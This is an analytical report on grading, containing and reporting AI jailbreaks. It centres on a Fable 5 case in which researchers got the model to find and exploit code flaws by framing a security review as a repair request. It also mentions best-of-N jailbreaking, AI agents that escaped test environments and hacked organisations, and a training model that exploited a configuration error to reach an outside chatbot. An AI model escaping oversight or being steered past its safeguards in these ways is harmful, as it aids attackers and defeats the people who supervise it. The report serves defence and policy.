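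In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the standard score for software flaws. Those criteria closely match three of the four CJS axes, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all Forum members, so the Forum probably built on the CJS draft. The resemblance doesn't establish that the new scale replaces CJS, or that a score on one converts to a level on the other.

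A scale from the Forum comes from a broader group of companies than one from Anthropic and its partners. A Frontier Model Forum report on its members' safety frameworks lists six companies: the four above, plus Meta and OpenAI. The list doesn't include SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, or any Chinese developer. Belonging to the Forum also doesn't commit a company to grading jailbreaks of its own models this way.

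### What happened to the software score

Anthropic and the Forum both drew on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, CVSS has given software makers, security teams and regulators a common language for nearly two decades, but has been much less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. The article cites research that found choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was equivalent to picking them at random.

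A CVSS score describes how bad a software flaw could be in theory. It leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision procedure that takes such factors into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the work.

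CJS has the same gap, because none of its axes measures whether attackers are using the jailbreak. Discoverability measures only how easily they could get it. A jailbreak that criminals are already using could therefore get the same initial score as one that nobody has tried. However, Anthropic's outline of 30 June did give an attack in progress on power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class.

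It should be easier to find out whether people are using a jailbreak than whether they are exploiting a software flaw. A company that sells a program usually can't see what happens on its customers' machines, but a developer that runs its own model can search past conversations for the technique. The search will miss some rewordings, but it can provide direct evidence of use, whereas EPSS only predicts exploitation. The result should appear beside the CJS level rather than as part of it, because it could change from one day to the next.

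The danger of a jailbreak also depends on where the model is running. The newsletter Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbroken customer-service chatbot with a jailbroken model that can act on a company's live systems. Even if the technique is the same, only the second could shut the company down. A developer can't know every customer's circumstances, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. The newsletter predicts that most won't, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

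A number can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports, as CVSS scores do by going to one decimal place. CJS avoids decimals, but its total can hide differences between jailbreaks. It adds up scores from 0 to 4 on four axes, so a secret jailbreak that gives expert-level help could get 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, and a famous one that barely improves on a scanner could get 1 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 6. Officials who heard only the level could not tell which kind they faced, so developers should publish all four scores. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that evaluators should disclose the limits of their results instead of presenting scores as complete measures of real-world risk.

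Finally, different reviewers may give the same flaw different scores. If two reviewers differed by only one point on each CJS axis, their totals could differ by four points, a quarter of the range. As the Amazon finding shows, they could differ by four points on discoverability alone. Anthropic and its partners could measure this disagreement with fairly little work by having several teams separately score the same dozen past jailbreaks. They could then rewrite the definitions wherever the scores diverge. Most of the dozen should be borderline cases, since nearly everyone will agree about a textbook SQL injection.

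### Who assigns the grade

Developers usually grade reports about their own models, and even well-connected researchers have little influence over the result. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers contest the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

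The rule against lowering a CJS level doesn't stop a developer from choosing low scores in the first place, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. A company that wanted a low grade would therefore argue that some other tool could already do the same thing. Others have reasons to exaggerate the severity. A reporter may be hoping for a bigger reward, and a government that has already taken a model offline will want to show that it was justified.

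Publishing the scoring rules, as Anthropic has done, helps outsiders only if they can also see how the developer applied them. For each graded jailbreak, a developer could publish the four scores, the date, the models and tools it used for comparison, and how many attempts each one needed, all without revealing the prompt. The number of attempts matters because it could determine whether the capability gain is scored 0 or 1.

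A right of appeal would deal with cases where publication isn't enough. A reporter who thought a grade was too low, or a developer who thought a government's grade was too high, could send the evidence to an outside body that would repeat the comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse could do this, since it would already have specialists and a shared standard. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If Anthropic had appealed that order to CAISI, few people would have considered the review independent, however honest the testers were.

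Appeals would also have to be quick. Using the higher grade until the appeal is decided would be safer, but it would reward anyone who exaggerated, so the outside body should at least reproduce the jailbreak first.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will have a credibility problem, and would prefer that an established standards group run it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers many kinds of AI flaw and had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author helped found that project and admits to being biased. The project's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it. It would still be an improvement, because the companies would share control with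 people from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, universities and banks.

According to the newsletter, the worst outcome would be for every developer and regulator to have a separate scale. By November 2026 there were at least five proposals, counting those from Anthropic, CNAS, 0DIN, OWASP and the Forum.

### Biological and chemical jailbreaks

Nothing as developed as CJS seems to exist for jailbreaks that unblock help with biological or chemical weapons. In their biological bounties, developers such as Anthropic mostly check whether a jailbreak is universal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* and *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, both from 2025, but these are about testing whole models.

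The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, also grades models, measuring the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. These rates are useful for comparing developers but don't measure how much damage a particular jailbreak could do.

0DIN's score comes closest. Thal (2026) announced in *JEF Framework Expansion* that it now covers chemical and biological threats, among other subjects. Software rates each answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains, and these ratings feed into the overall score. For anthrax, the software checks for particular technical details, and 0DIN accepts a submission for its bounty at 70% or more. This method is consistent and takes little work, but an answer can rate highly for containing the expected kinds of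 detail even if those details are wrong. The score also doesn't measure capability gain, so textbook information could rate as highly as something new.

Developers couldn't apply CJS to biology without changing it. It gives its highest capability scores to jailbreaks that help experts, whereas a major worry in biology is that a model could let a novice do what only experts can do now. Scoring breadth would also mislead, because reliable instructions for one dangerous pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe even if the technique unblocked nothing else. Reviewers also couldn't safely test the instructions by making a weapon, whereas they can test hacking code by running it on an isolated computer.

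A biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a model's answer doesn't supply. CSIS recommends that evaluators identify which bottleneck a model removes or weakens and which physical constraints remain. A severity scale for biological jailbreaks could use these findings as an axis in place of ease of weaponisation.

The rule about zero would need the most care. Much of the relevant science is public, so a reviewer who checked a model's answer one fact at a time might find every fact in a library and grade the answer zero. But a novice may struggle most with knowing which facts matter and how they fit together. Reviewers should therefore compare the whole answer with what a novice could put together in the same time using a search engine and the models already available.

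## Containing and fixing a confirmed jailbreak

After confirming a jailbreak, a developer can respond in ways that range from closing a few accounts to switching off the model. A serious case usually calls for several measures, starting with a crude one while engineers build a better one.

| Measure | How fast it works | Cost to users | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close misusing accounts | Minutes, once staff have found them | Very little, if they are the right accounts | The attacker gets another account |
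| Block the reported technique | Hours for a simple filter | A few blocked harmless requests | The attacker rewords the prompt |
| Retrain a classifier against the wider class | Days to weeks | More false alarms | Some variants differ too much from the training examples |
| Widen the safety margin | Hours, if it only means changing a setting | Many more false alarms | The harmful request looks clearly harmless |
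| Restrict a capability to verified users | Days if a vetting programme exists, otherwise much longer | Unverified defenders lose it | Thieves steal a verified user's login |
| Withdraw the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Everyone loses the model | Attackers switch to another model |

Apart from the Fable 5 figure, these times are rough estimates.

### Acting against accounts

Closing an account stops one person from using the jailbreak, but the jailbreak still works from other accounts. The account may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts to misuse the company's models involved business customers' stolen credentials. Closing such an account can cut off a legitimate company while the thief switches to another login.

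Closing accounts works better alongside a block. Suppose a classifier stops a technique 99% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). If the developer suspends any account after ten blocked attempts, that chance falls to about 10% per account. But programmers whose ordinary work triggers the classifier would also reach ten blocks, so the developer has to consider other information about an account before suspending it. Anthropic already uses "account trust signals" to avoid blocking legitimate requests to its later Opus models.

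### The Fable 5 repair

A filter that looks for the exact wording of a reported prompt is quick to build but easy to evade. A classifier trained on many examples of the same behaviour covers more wordings but takes longer to build. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to produce one for Fable 5 that satisfied officials.

The new classifier, like Fable 5's existing ones, sends flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker.

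The fallback makes false alarms less annoying, because a programmer gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms in coding and debugging, but even a small increase would matter for long tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, a coding job that takes 50 requests has about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. At 2%, the chance is about 64%. This calculation treats the errors as independent, but in practice they probably cluster in projects that involve security.

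Anthropic could have avoided the interruptions by secretly making Fable 5's answers worse. It launched the model with such a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. After what Willison described as a "huge outcry", the company apologised and made the fallback visible. Telling users about the fallback helps attackers, who learn immediately which wordings fail, but hiding it would leave honest programmers relying on deliberately worse code.

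It is unclear how far the fix extends beyond the reported technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a filter tuned to one known technique, which does nothing about undiscovered ones. Anthropic wrote that the classifier targets the behaviour described in the report, which could include other ways of asking for the same thing. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show whether the classifier blocks others.

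### Why the ability remains

The classifier intercepts requests but doesn't change Fable 5 itself so, as Tom's Hardware points out, the model can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An attacker who finds a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise can therefore use the full ability. Training the model to lose the ability would be a more thorough fix, but it would also stop the model from repairing security flaws, because it has to recognise them first.

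The fallback model, Opus 4.8, has much of this ability too. It matched Fable 5 when Anthropic gave it the tasks from Amazon's report, so someone whose request goes to Opus 4.8 may get equivalent help unless that model's safeguards block it. This design is reasonable, since there is little point in withholding help that weaker models can give. But the fix therefore protects people only on harder tasks, such as building a working browser exploit, where the shared Mythos model far outperforms Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish a separate blocking rate for those tasks.

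### Wider margins, verified users and withdrawal

If a classifier gives each request a danger score, the developer can widen the safety margin by lowering the score at which requests are blocked. This requires no retraining and also catches unreported variants that look slightly suspicious. It works less well when the attacker makes a harmful request look like routine work, as Amazon's researchers did by presenting a security review as a repair job. A margin wide enough to block all repair requests would also block much of what programmers use the model for.

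Verifying users helps where classifiers can't, because a professional tester and a criminal may send identical requests. Anthropic intends to keep blocking exploit writing in Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to "known good actors". OpenAI offers vetted specialists more capable services, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Verification disadvantages people who struggle to prove who they are, such as students and independent researchers.

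However, a verification programme doesn't fix a jailbreak by itself. If the public model still has the restricted ability, only its classifiers keep unverified people from using it, and the jailbreak gets past them. The developer would have to restrict access to the whole model, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5, and give the public a weaker one.

If only the developer and its partners run a model, withdrawing it stops every use of the jailbreak. But defenders also lose the model, and attackers may be able to get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports that while Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the highest score of any accessible model on a test of long tasks.

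A less drastic response is to disable a model's tools or go back to an earlier model, as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) suggests. In June, Anthropic could in principle have sent all coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier, and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. A classifier can recognise code much more easily than bad intentions. It isn't known whether officials would have accepted this arrangement.

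Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to "excessive system-wide suspension". A developer that can show that nobody has misused a jailbreak has a much better case for keeping the model online.

### What stored logs can show

Staff look for earlier misuse by searching stored conversations for the reported prompt and rewordings of it. They group the matches by account and read the answers to see what help the model gave. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each prompt and answer, along with the user's identity, the model version and any tools the model used.

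Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one gets through. Each variation may look like an odd but harmless message on its own, and storing them together makes the attack visible.

Since launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has kept their prompts and answers for 30 days, and it applies the same rule to their successors. When Amazon reported its finding, those records went back to Fable 5's launch, but they won't show the full history of a jailbreak that criminals have used quietly for months. If the developer takes ten days to confirm a report and keeps deleting data in the meantime, it can search only the 20 days before the report arrived. Anthropic's *Covered Models* exempts data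 under a safety investigation from deletion, so staff should open an investigation as soon as a credible report arrives. They would still have to decide whose conversations to preserve, because preserving everyone's would mean keeping all data indefinitely.

The new rule reduced privacy mainly for businesses, because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations. Some companies had negotiated contracts that barred Anthropic from keeping their data, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that the rule overrode those agreements with no way to opt out. This was a serious problem for banks, law firms and drug companies, which often have to control who sees confidential material.

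By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These controls reduce the risk of snooping, but a court could still demand the conversations, or a hacker could steal them.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic softened the rule less than three months after launch. Anthropic planned to phase in a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from autumn 2026. The programme lets business customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models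 for internal work without retention.

This is a sensible compromise for a bank worried about stolen logins, but it makes jailbreaks harder to investigate. The customer's staff know who should be using the account, but they may not recognise a new jailbreak. Anthropic's specialists would recognise it but may never see the conversation. OpenAI has announced a system that monitors for misuse without keeping business customers' prompts or answers. Unless someone else keeps the prompts, investigators can't search them later for a technique that was unknown when the attacker used it.

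### Three approaches to incident response

For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The announcement sets no deadlines for less severe classes and doesn't specify when the company would withdraw a model. Waiting for confirmation could be a mistake if an attack is already under way. A temporary filter or a limit on requests is easy to reverse, so the developer could impose one while still grading the jailbreak.

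OpenAI's threshold for investigating is lower. Under *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, the company investigates any breach of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the document in detail. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts. Employees can propose an incident for publication, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports.

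Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff decide whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is, limit the damage, find the cause, and then work on a longer-term fix. The framework sets no time limits for these steps and requires a review afterwards only "if needed".

OpenAI's timings from an incident that wasn't a jailbreak suggest where delays arise. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but people still have to decide whether to give one. That decision may take longer with a jailbreak, because they first have to agree that the output is dangerous.

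The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is clearer about who decides to take a model offline. Its sample plan makes an incident commander accountable for the decision. Engineers carry it out after consulting lawyers, and the communications team is kept informed. The group's framework also tells staff to copy the evidence before they contain the problem. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, similarly advises companies to plan how to preserve prompts, outputs and records of tool use before these disappear.

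But the framework covers many problems, from corrupted training data to biased decisions, and gives little advice on jailbreaks. One of its containment measures for a basic language model is to lower the "temperature", which makes answers less random. This could backfire, because a jailbreak that already works most of the time might then work almost every time.

### Testing before closing an incident

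A developer should complete five checks before it closes an incident:

- **The reported technique.** Engineers run it on a saved copy of the old configuration, to make sure the test is valid, and then on the repaired one. To support a claim of at least 99% blocking with 95% confidence, they need about 300 independent attempts without a success.
- **Variants and harder tasks.** People who did not build the fix try to get around it. The reporter is a good choice, having beaten the safeguards once already.
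- **Other routes.** Engineers repeat the tests on the developer's apps, its programming interface and partners' cloud services, and check what the fallback model gives away.
- **Harmless work.** Product staff run the same sample of ordinary requests through the old and new safeguards and record how many more the new ones block.
- **Earlier misuse.** Investigators finish searching the logs and record which customers' conversations they could not search.

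The developer can do all of this itself for a minor jailbreak. For a severe one, a government institute or another outside tester should repeat the first two checks. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic has promised to let government partners test future fixes independently. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether Amazon's researchers tried to break the new classifier.

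The incident commander can then restore service in stages, with extra monitoring. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends reviewing the incident within one to two weeks of resolving it. The developer should also add the reported prompts and their variants to the tests it runs before every update, because a later change to the model or its classifiers could make the jailbreak work again.

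## Telling governments and other developers

A developer may need to tell people outside the company about a jailbreak long before fixing it, because other developers' models may have the same weakness and officials may need to warn likely targets. In June 2026 no rule governed such warnings, and by most accounts officials learned of Amazon's finding from a phone call from Andy Jassy.

The Frontier Model Forum, in its May 2026 brief, separates three activities that people often confuse:

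- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, in which the participants both give and receive.
- **Incident reporting** is a one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing a problem while it is happening. The developer's own staff lead it, sometimes with help from outside investigators or government agencies.

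Jassy's call started as voluntary information sharing, since no known law required it. Officials treated it as a national security incident report, and about a day later they ordered a response that Anthropic opposed. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory duties, and an export ban is a much stronger deterrent than those duties. Since June, a company that finds a jailbreak in a partner's model has had to consider whether telling an official could lead to the model being taken offline.

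### The Forum's sharing agreement

Developers already have a private channel for telling each other about jailbreaks. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular groups of attackers, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had earlier helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

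In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that the members had used the agreement to exchange "jailbreak repositories", which are presumably collections of known techniques. A developer can run a competitor's collection against its own model to find out which techniques work. This is useful for routine testing, but it helps in an emergency only if members add new jailbreaks within hours or days.

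The Forum has not published how many jailbreaks its members have shared or how quickly. It credits the agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no example of a jailbreak that one company reported and another then fixed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. Both accounts could be accurate, because the exchanges are confidential and members may share jailbreaks their own staff find more readily than those outsiders report.

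Forum members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. Telling a government is not on the list. If Anthropic had warned Amazon about a jailbreak through the Forum, Amazon might have needed permission to pass it on to officials. This limit probably makes companies more candid with each other, but it could be dangerous if a member received evidence of an attack in progress. A sensible exception would let any member alert a government when lives are at risk.

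The agreement also leaves out some of the developers who most need warnings, such as SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was very easy to jailbreak, and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies. For now, a member that finds a jailbreak affecting every developer's models has to contact non-members directly or use an intermediary such as CERT/CC.

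### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. Competitors may still talk to each other, but exchanging commercial secrets can be illegal in itself or serve as evidence of a forbidden agreement.

A warning that contains a jailbreak, the affected models and a suggested fix should carry little legal risk, because it helps every recipient make a safer product. The risk grows if the conversation moves on to launch dates, prices or unreleased models. Joint decisions are riskier still. Suppose three developers find that one jailbreak works on all their best models and agree to withdraw them until everyone has a fix. Customers would lose all three products at once because of an agreement between competitors, even if the motive was safety. Sharing the evidence and letting each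 company decide for itself would be much safer legally.

An embargo on the details is easier to defend, since it restricts what companies publish about a flaw and leaves them free to compete on everything else. But it could hide from customers that one developer fixed the flaw in two days and another took four months. Setting an end date in advance would reduce this risk.

In testimony to Congress eight days before the Fable 5 order, the Forum's director called for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's members evidently find the antitrust risk manageable, because their lawyers helped define the agreement's scope and protections. The uncertainty matters more to a company that has no such agreement and wants to warn a non-member outside working hours.

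Export controls may also limit what a US developer can share. A detailed notice may include code that a restricted model wrote, and the recipient may be a foreign company or employ foreign engineers. It is unclear how much of such a notice the developer could send without a licence. The safest course is to send a description of the jailbreak first, and the outputs only after lawyers have checked them.

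### When the law requires a report

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. None of these laws seems to require developers to report an ordinary jailbreak that has caused no harm.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, whose amended text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended act in March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds exact deadlines.

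| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours after discovery |
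| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" under the Act; between 2 and 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The fourth requires no harm, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, whereas in a jailbreak a user tricks the model.

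Even a very harmful jailbreak could fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write an exploit, then personally directs an attack that costs hospitals $2 billion. Read literally, the law might not require the developer to report this, because a human supervised the attack.

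SB 53 also differs from Cyber Jailbreak Severity in what it counts as already available. It excludes information that people can get in a similar form from public sources, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's main argument about Amazon's finding, that weaker models could do the same work, would therefore not be enough to qualify for this exclusion.

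SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to covering jailbreaks. It would have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including critical failures of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not happened. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could arguably have qualified.

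The EU's threshold for harm is much lower than California's. If a jailbroken model helped someone kill one person, the developer might have to report it in the EU but not in California. A developer that found the jailbreak before anyone misused it would still have no clear duty to report it.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A severe jailbreak that the company refuses to fix could be such a danger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report that danger to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law also doesn't protect outside evaluation providers from retaliation, so an employee could be safer reporting a jailbreak than the outside testers who discovered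 it.

Developers could also make their own promises legally binding by putting them in their safety frameworks, which both states require large developers to publish and follow. If a developer promised in its framework to tell the government about every severe jailbreak within 24 hours, breaking that promise would violate the law. In New York the penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer could remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This seems the easiest way to create a firm duty without new legislation.

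The public will learn little from the state reports. People can't obtain them through public records requests in California (CalMatters, 2025), and New York's law has a similar exemption. Both states will publish summaries instead. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to describe a jailbreak frankly, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies are reporting what they should.

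### The October 2026 guidance

The most detailed federal advice on AI incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. NIST's staff include the testers at CAISSI (formerly CAISI). The guidance followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies got out of test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

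Because of that origin, the guidance concerns "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. According to a footnote, an agent's actions count as instructed if they result from instructions an attacker planted in text the agent reads. A jailbroken model is also doing what someone asked, so a jailbreak on its own appears to fall outside the definition.

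With an agent, a jailbreak could be hard to distinguish from a control incident. Suppose a user jailbreaks an agent and tells it to break into one company's server. The agent does so, then attacks a second company that the user never mentioned. The first attack results from the jailbreak, but the second could be a control incident. The developer would need the agent's full logs to tell them apart.

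Guidance about agents that exceed their instructions can reasonably leave out jailbreaks, but the omission means the federal government still has no comparable advice for disputes like the one that took Fable 5 offline. NIST may eventually provide some. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people that also considered harm from misuse. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.) NIST plans to work on information sharing and on how to divide responsibilities among model developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

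Developers can borrow much of the October guidance in the meantime. It treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices. For a jailbreak, the affected parties would include other developers whose models are vulnerable to the same technique, cloud companies that host the model, and customers whose accounts attackers have used. A developer could keep a separate contact list for each group.

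NIST, NSA and CISA also define a "near-miss" as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. A similar category would suit a serious jailbreak that nobody has misused. The developer could report it without claiming that an attack had happened, and officials would know that they may have time to investigate.

The agencies recommend setting severity criteria in advance and running drills that include reporting. A developer could base a drill on the Fable 5 case, including the 90-minute deadline, to find out whether staff know whom to call and what they can show.

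### Voluntary arrangements with the US government

CISA's 2025 AI collaboration playbook is meant to help government and industry work together on AI security incidents. It grew out of two exercises. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure were among those who tested a draft in the second exercise.

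Jailbreaks don't fit the playbook well. SecurityWeek reported that one of the exercises concerned incidents that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or connected systems, and disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. Nelson (2026) says in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that an AI system that is the "victim or target" of an attack meets the working definition shared with the playbook.

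A jailbreak that makes a company's AI agent leak customer files clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent also qualifies, because it defeats the chatbot's safeguards but the service keeps running and no data leaks. The people in danger are those the user might later attack. CISA could settle this by stating that a successful attack on a model's safeguards qualifies even if the model otherwise works normally.

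The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for another possible channel, which Anthropic describes as an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse". Judging by its name, it is probably mainly for software flaws, such as those Mythos 5 can find in other people's programs. It might accept jailbreaks too, but its staff would need different skills to check them, such as a knowledge of biology to assess a model's advice on pathogens.

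Anthropic committed to take part in the clearinghouse when Fable 5 returned. It also promised to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" when it learns of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to give officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. This is the most specific public promise by a developer in response to the June dispute, but it has no deadline and doesn't define "significant".

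The order of the steps is also a problem, because Anthropic will investigate and grade a jailbreak before deciding whether to notify anyone. It considered Amazon's finding minor, so if it had followed this promise literally, it might not have told the government about the jailbreak that led to the promise. Officials could still have learned of it from Amazon and concluded that Anthropic was hiding something.

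To fix this, Anthropic could define "significant" by a level on the severity scale it is developing. It could also notify the government about any jailbreak whose severity is disputed, or which another organisation is likely to report, even if Anthropic's own staff consider it trivial. The second change matters more, because developers and officials are most likely to clash over cases they grade differently.

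It is also unclear who the "appropriate government counterparts" are. Anthropic says it worked on the June executive order with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies. If a developer can choose among these, two offices may get different accounts of the same jailbreak. CAISSI would be the natural first contact, since its staff can test the claim. They should also know the model already, because Anthropic has promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them.

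### What a first notice should contain

A first notice should give recipients enough information to decide how urgently to act, without implying that the investigation is over. California and New York require incident reports to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A jailbreak notice needs more detail. The example below, based on later accounts of Amazon's report, shows what Amazon or Anthropic could have written on 11 June.

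| Part of the notice | What it could have said about Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Facts | Fable 5 refused to review code for security flaws but found and corrected them when researchers asked for a repair. In one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. The flaws were already known or planted. |
| Confidence | High that the model produced these outputs, because Amazon's researchers saw them. Low that the technique gives attackers anything new. |
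| Unknown | Whether it works on harder tasks, whether weaker models can do the same, and whether anyone has misused it. |
| Affected models | Fable 5. The researchers also gave the code to Mythos and Opus. Nobody has yet tested other companies' models. |
| Handling limits | Recipients may share this only with colleagues who need it to test or respond. The prompts will follow separately. |
| Next step | The name of a technical contact, the time of the next update, and any help the sender needs. |

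The confidence line should give a separate level for each claim. "We are confident in this report" could mean that the output is real, that the jailbreak is dangerous, or both. Officials who read only that sentence might assume both. Where possible, the sender should use counts, such as "the technique worked in six of 20 attempts", instead of adjectives.

Senders will be most tempted to leave out the list of unknowns, because it makes them look unprepared. In June that list would have been the most useful part, because everyone involved would have seen that the main question was still open and that testers could answer it.

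The first notice shouldn't contain the working prompt, because a minister or cabinet secretary doesn't need it. Government testers and other developers' safety teams need the prompt to check their own models. The sender can give it to them through a secure channel once they have confirmed who will handle it.

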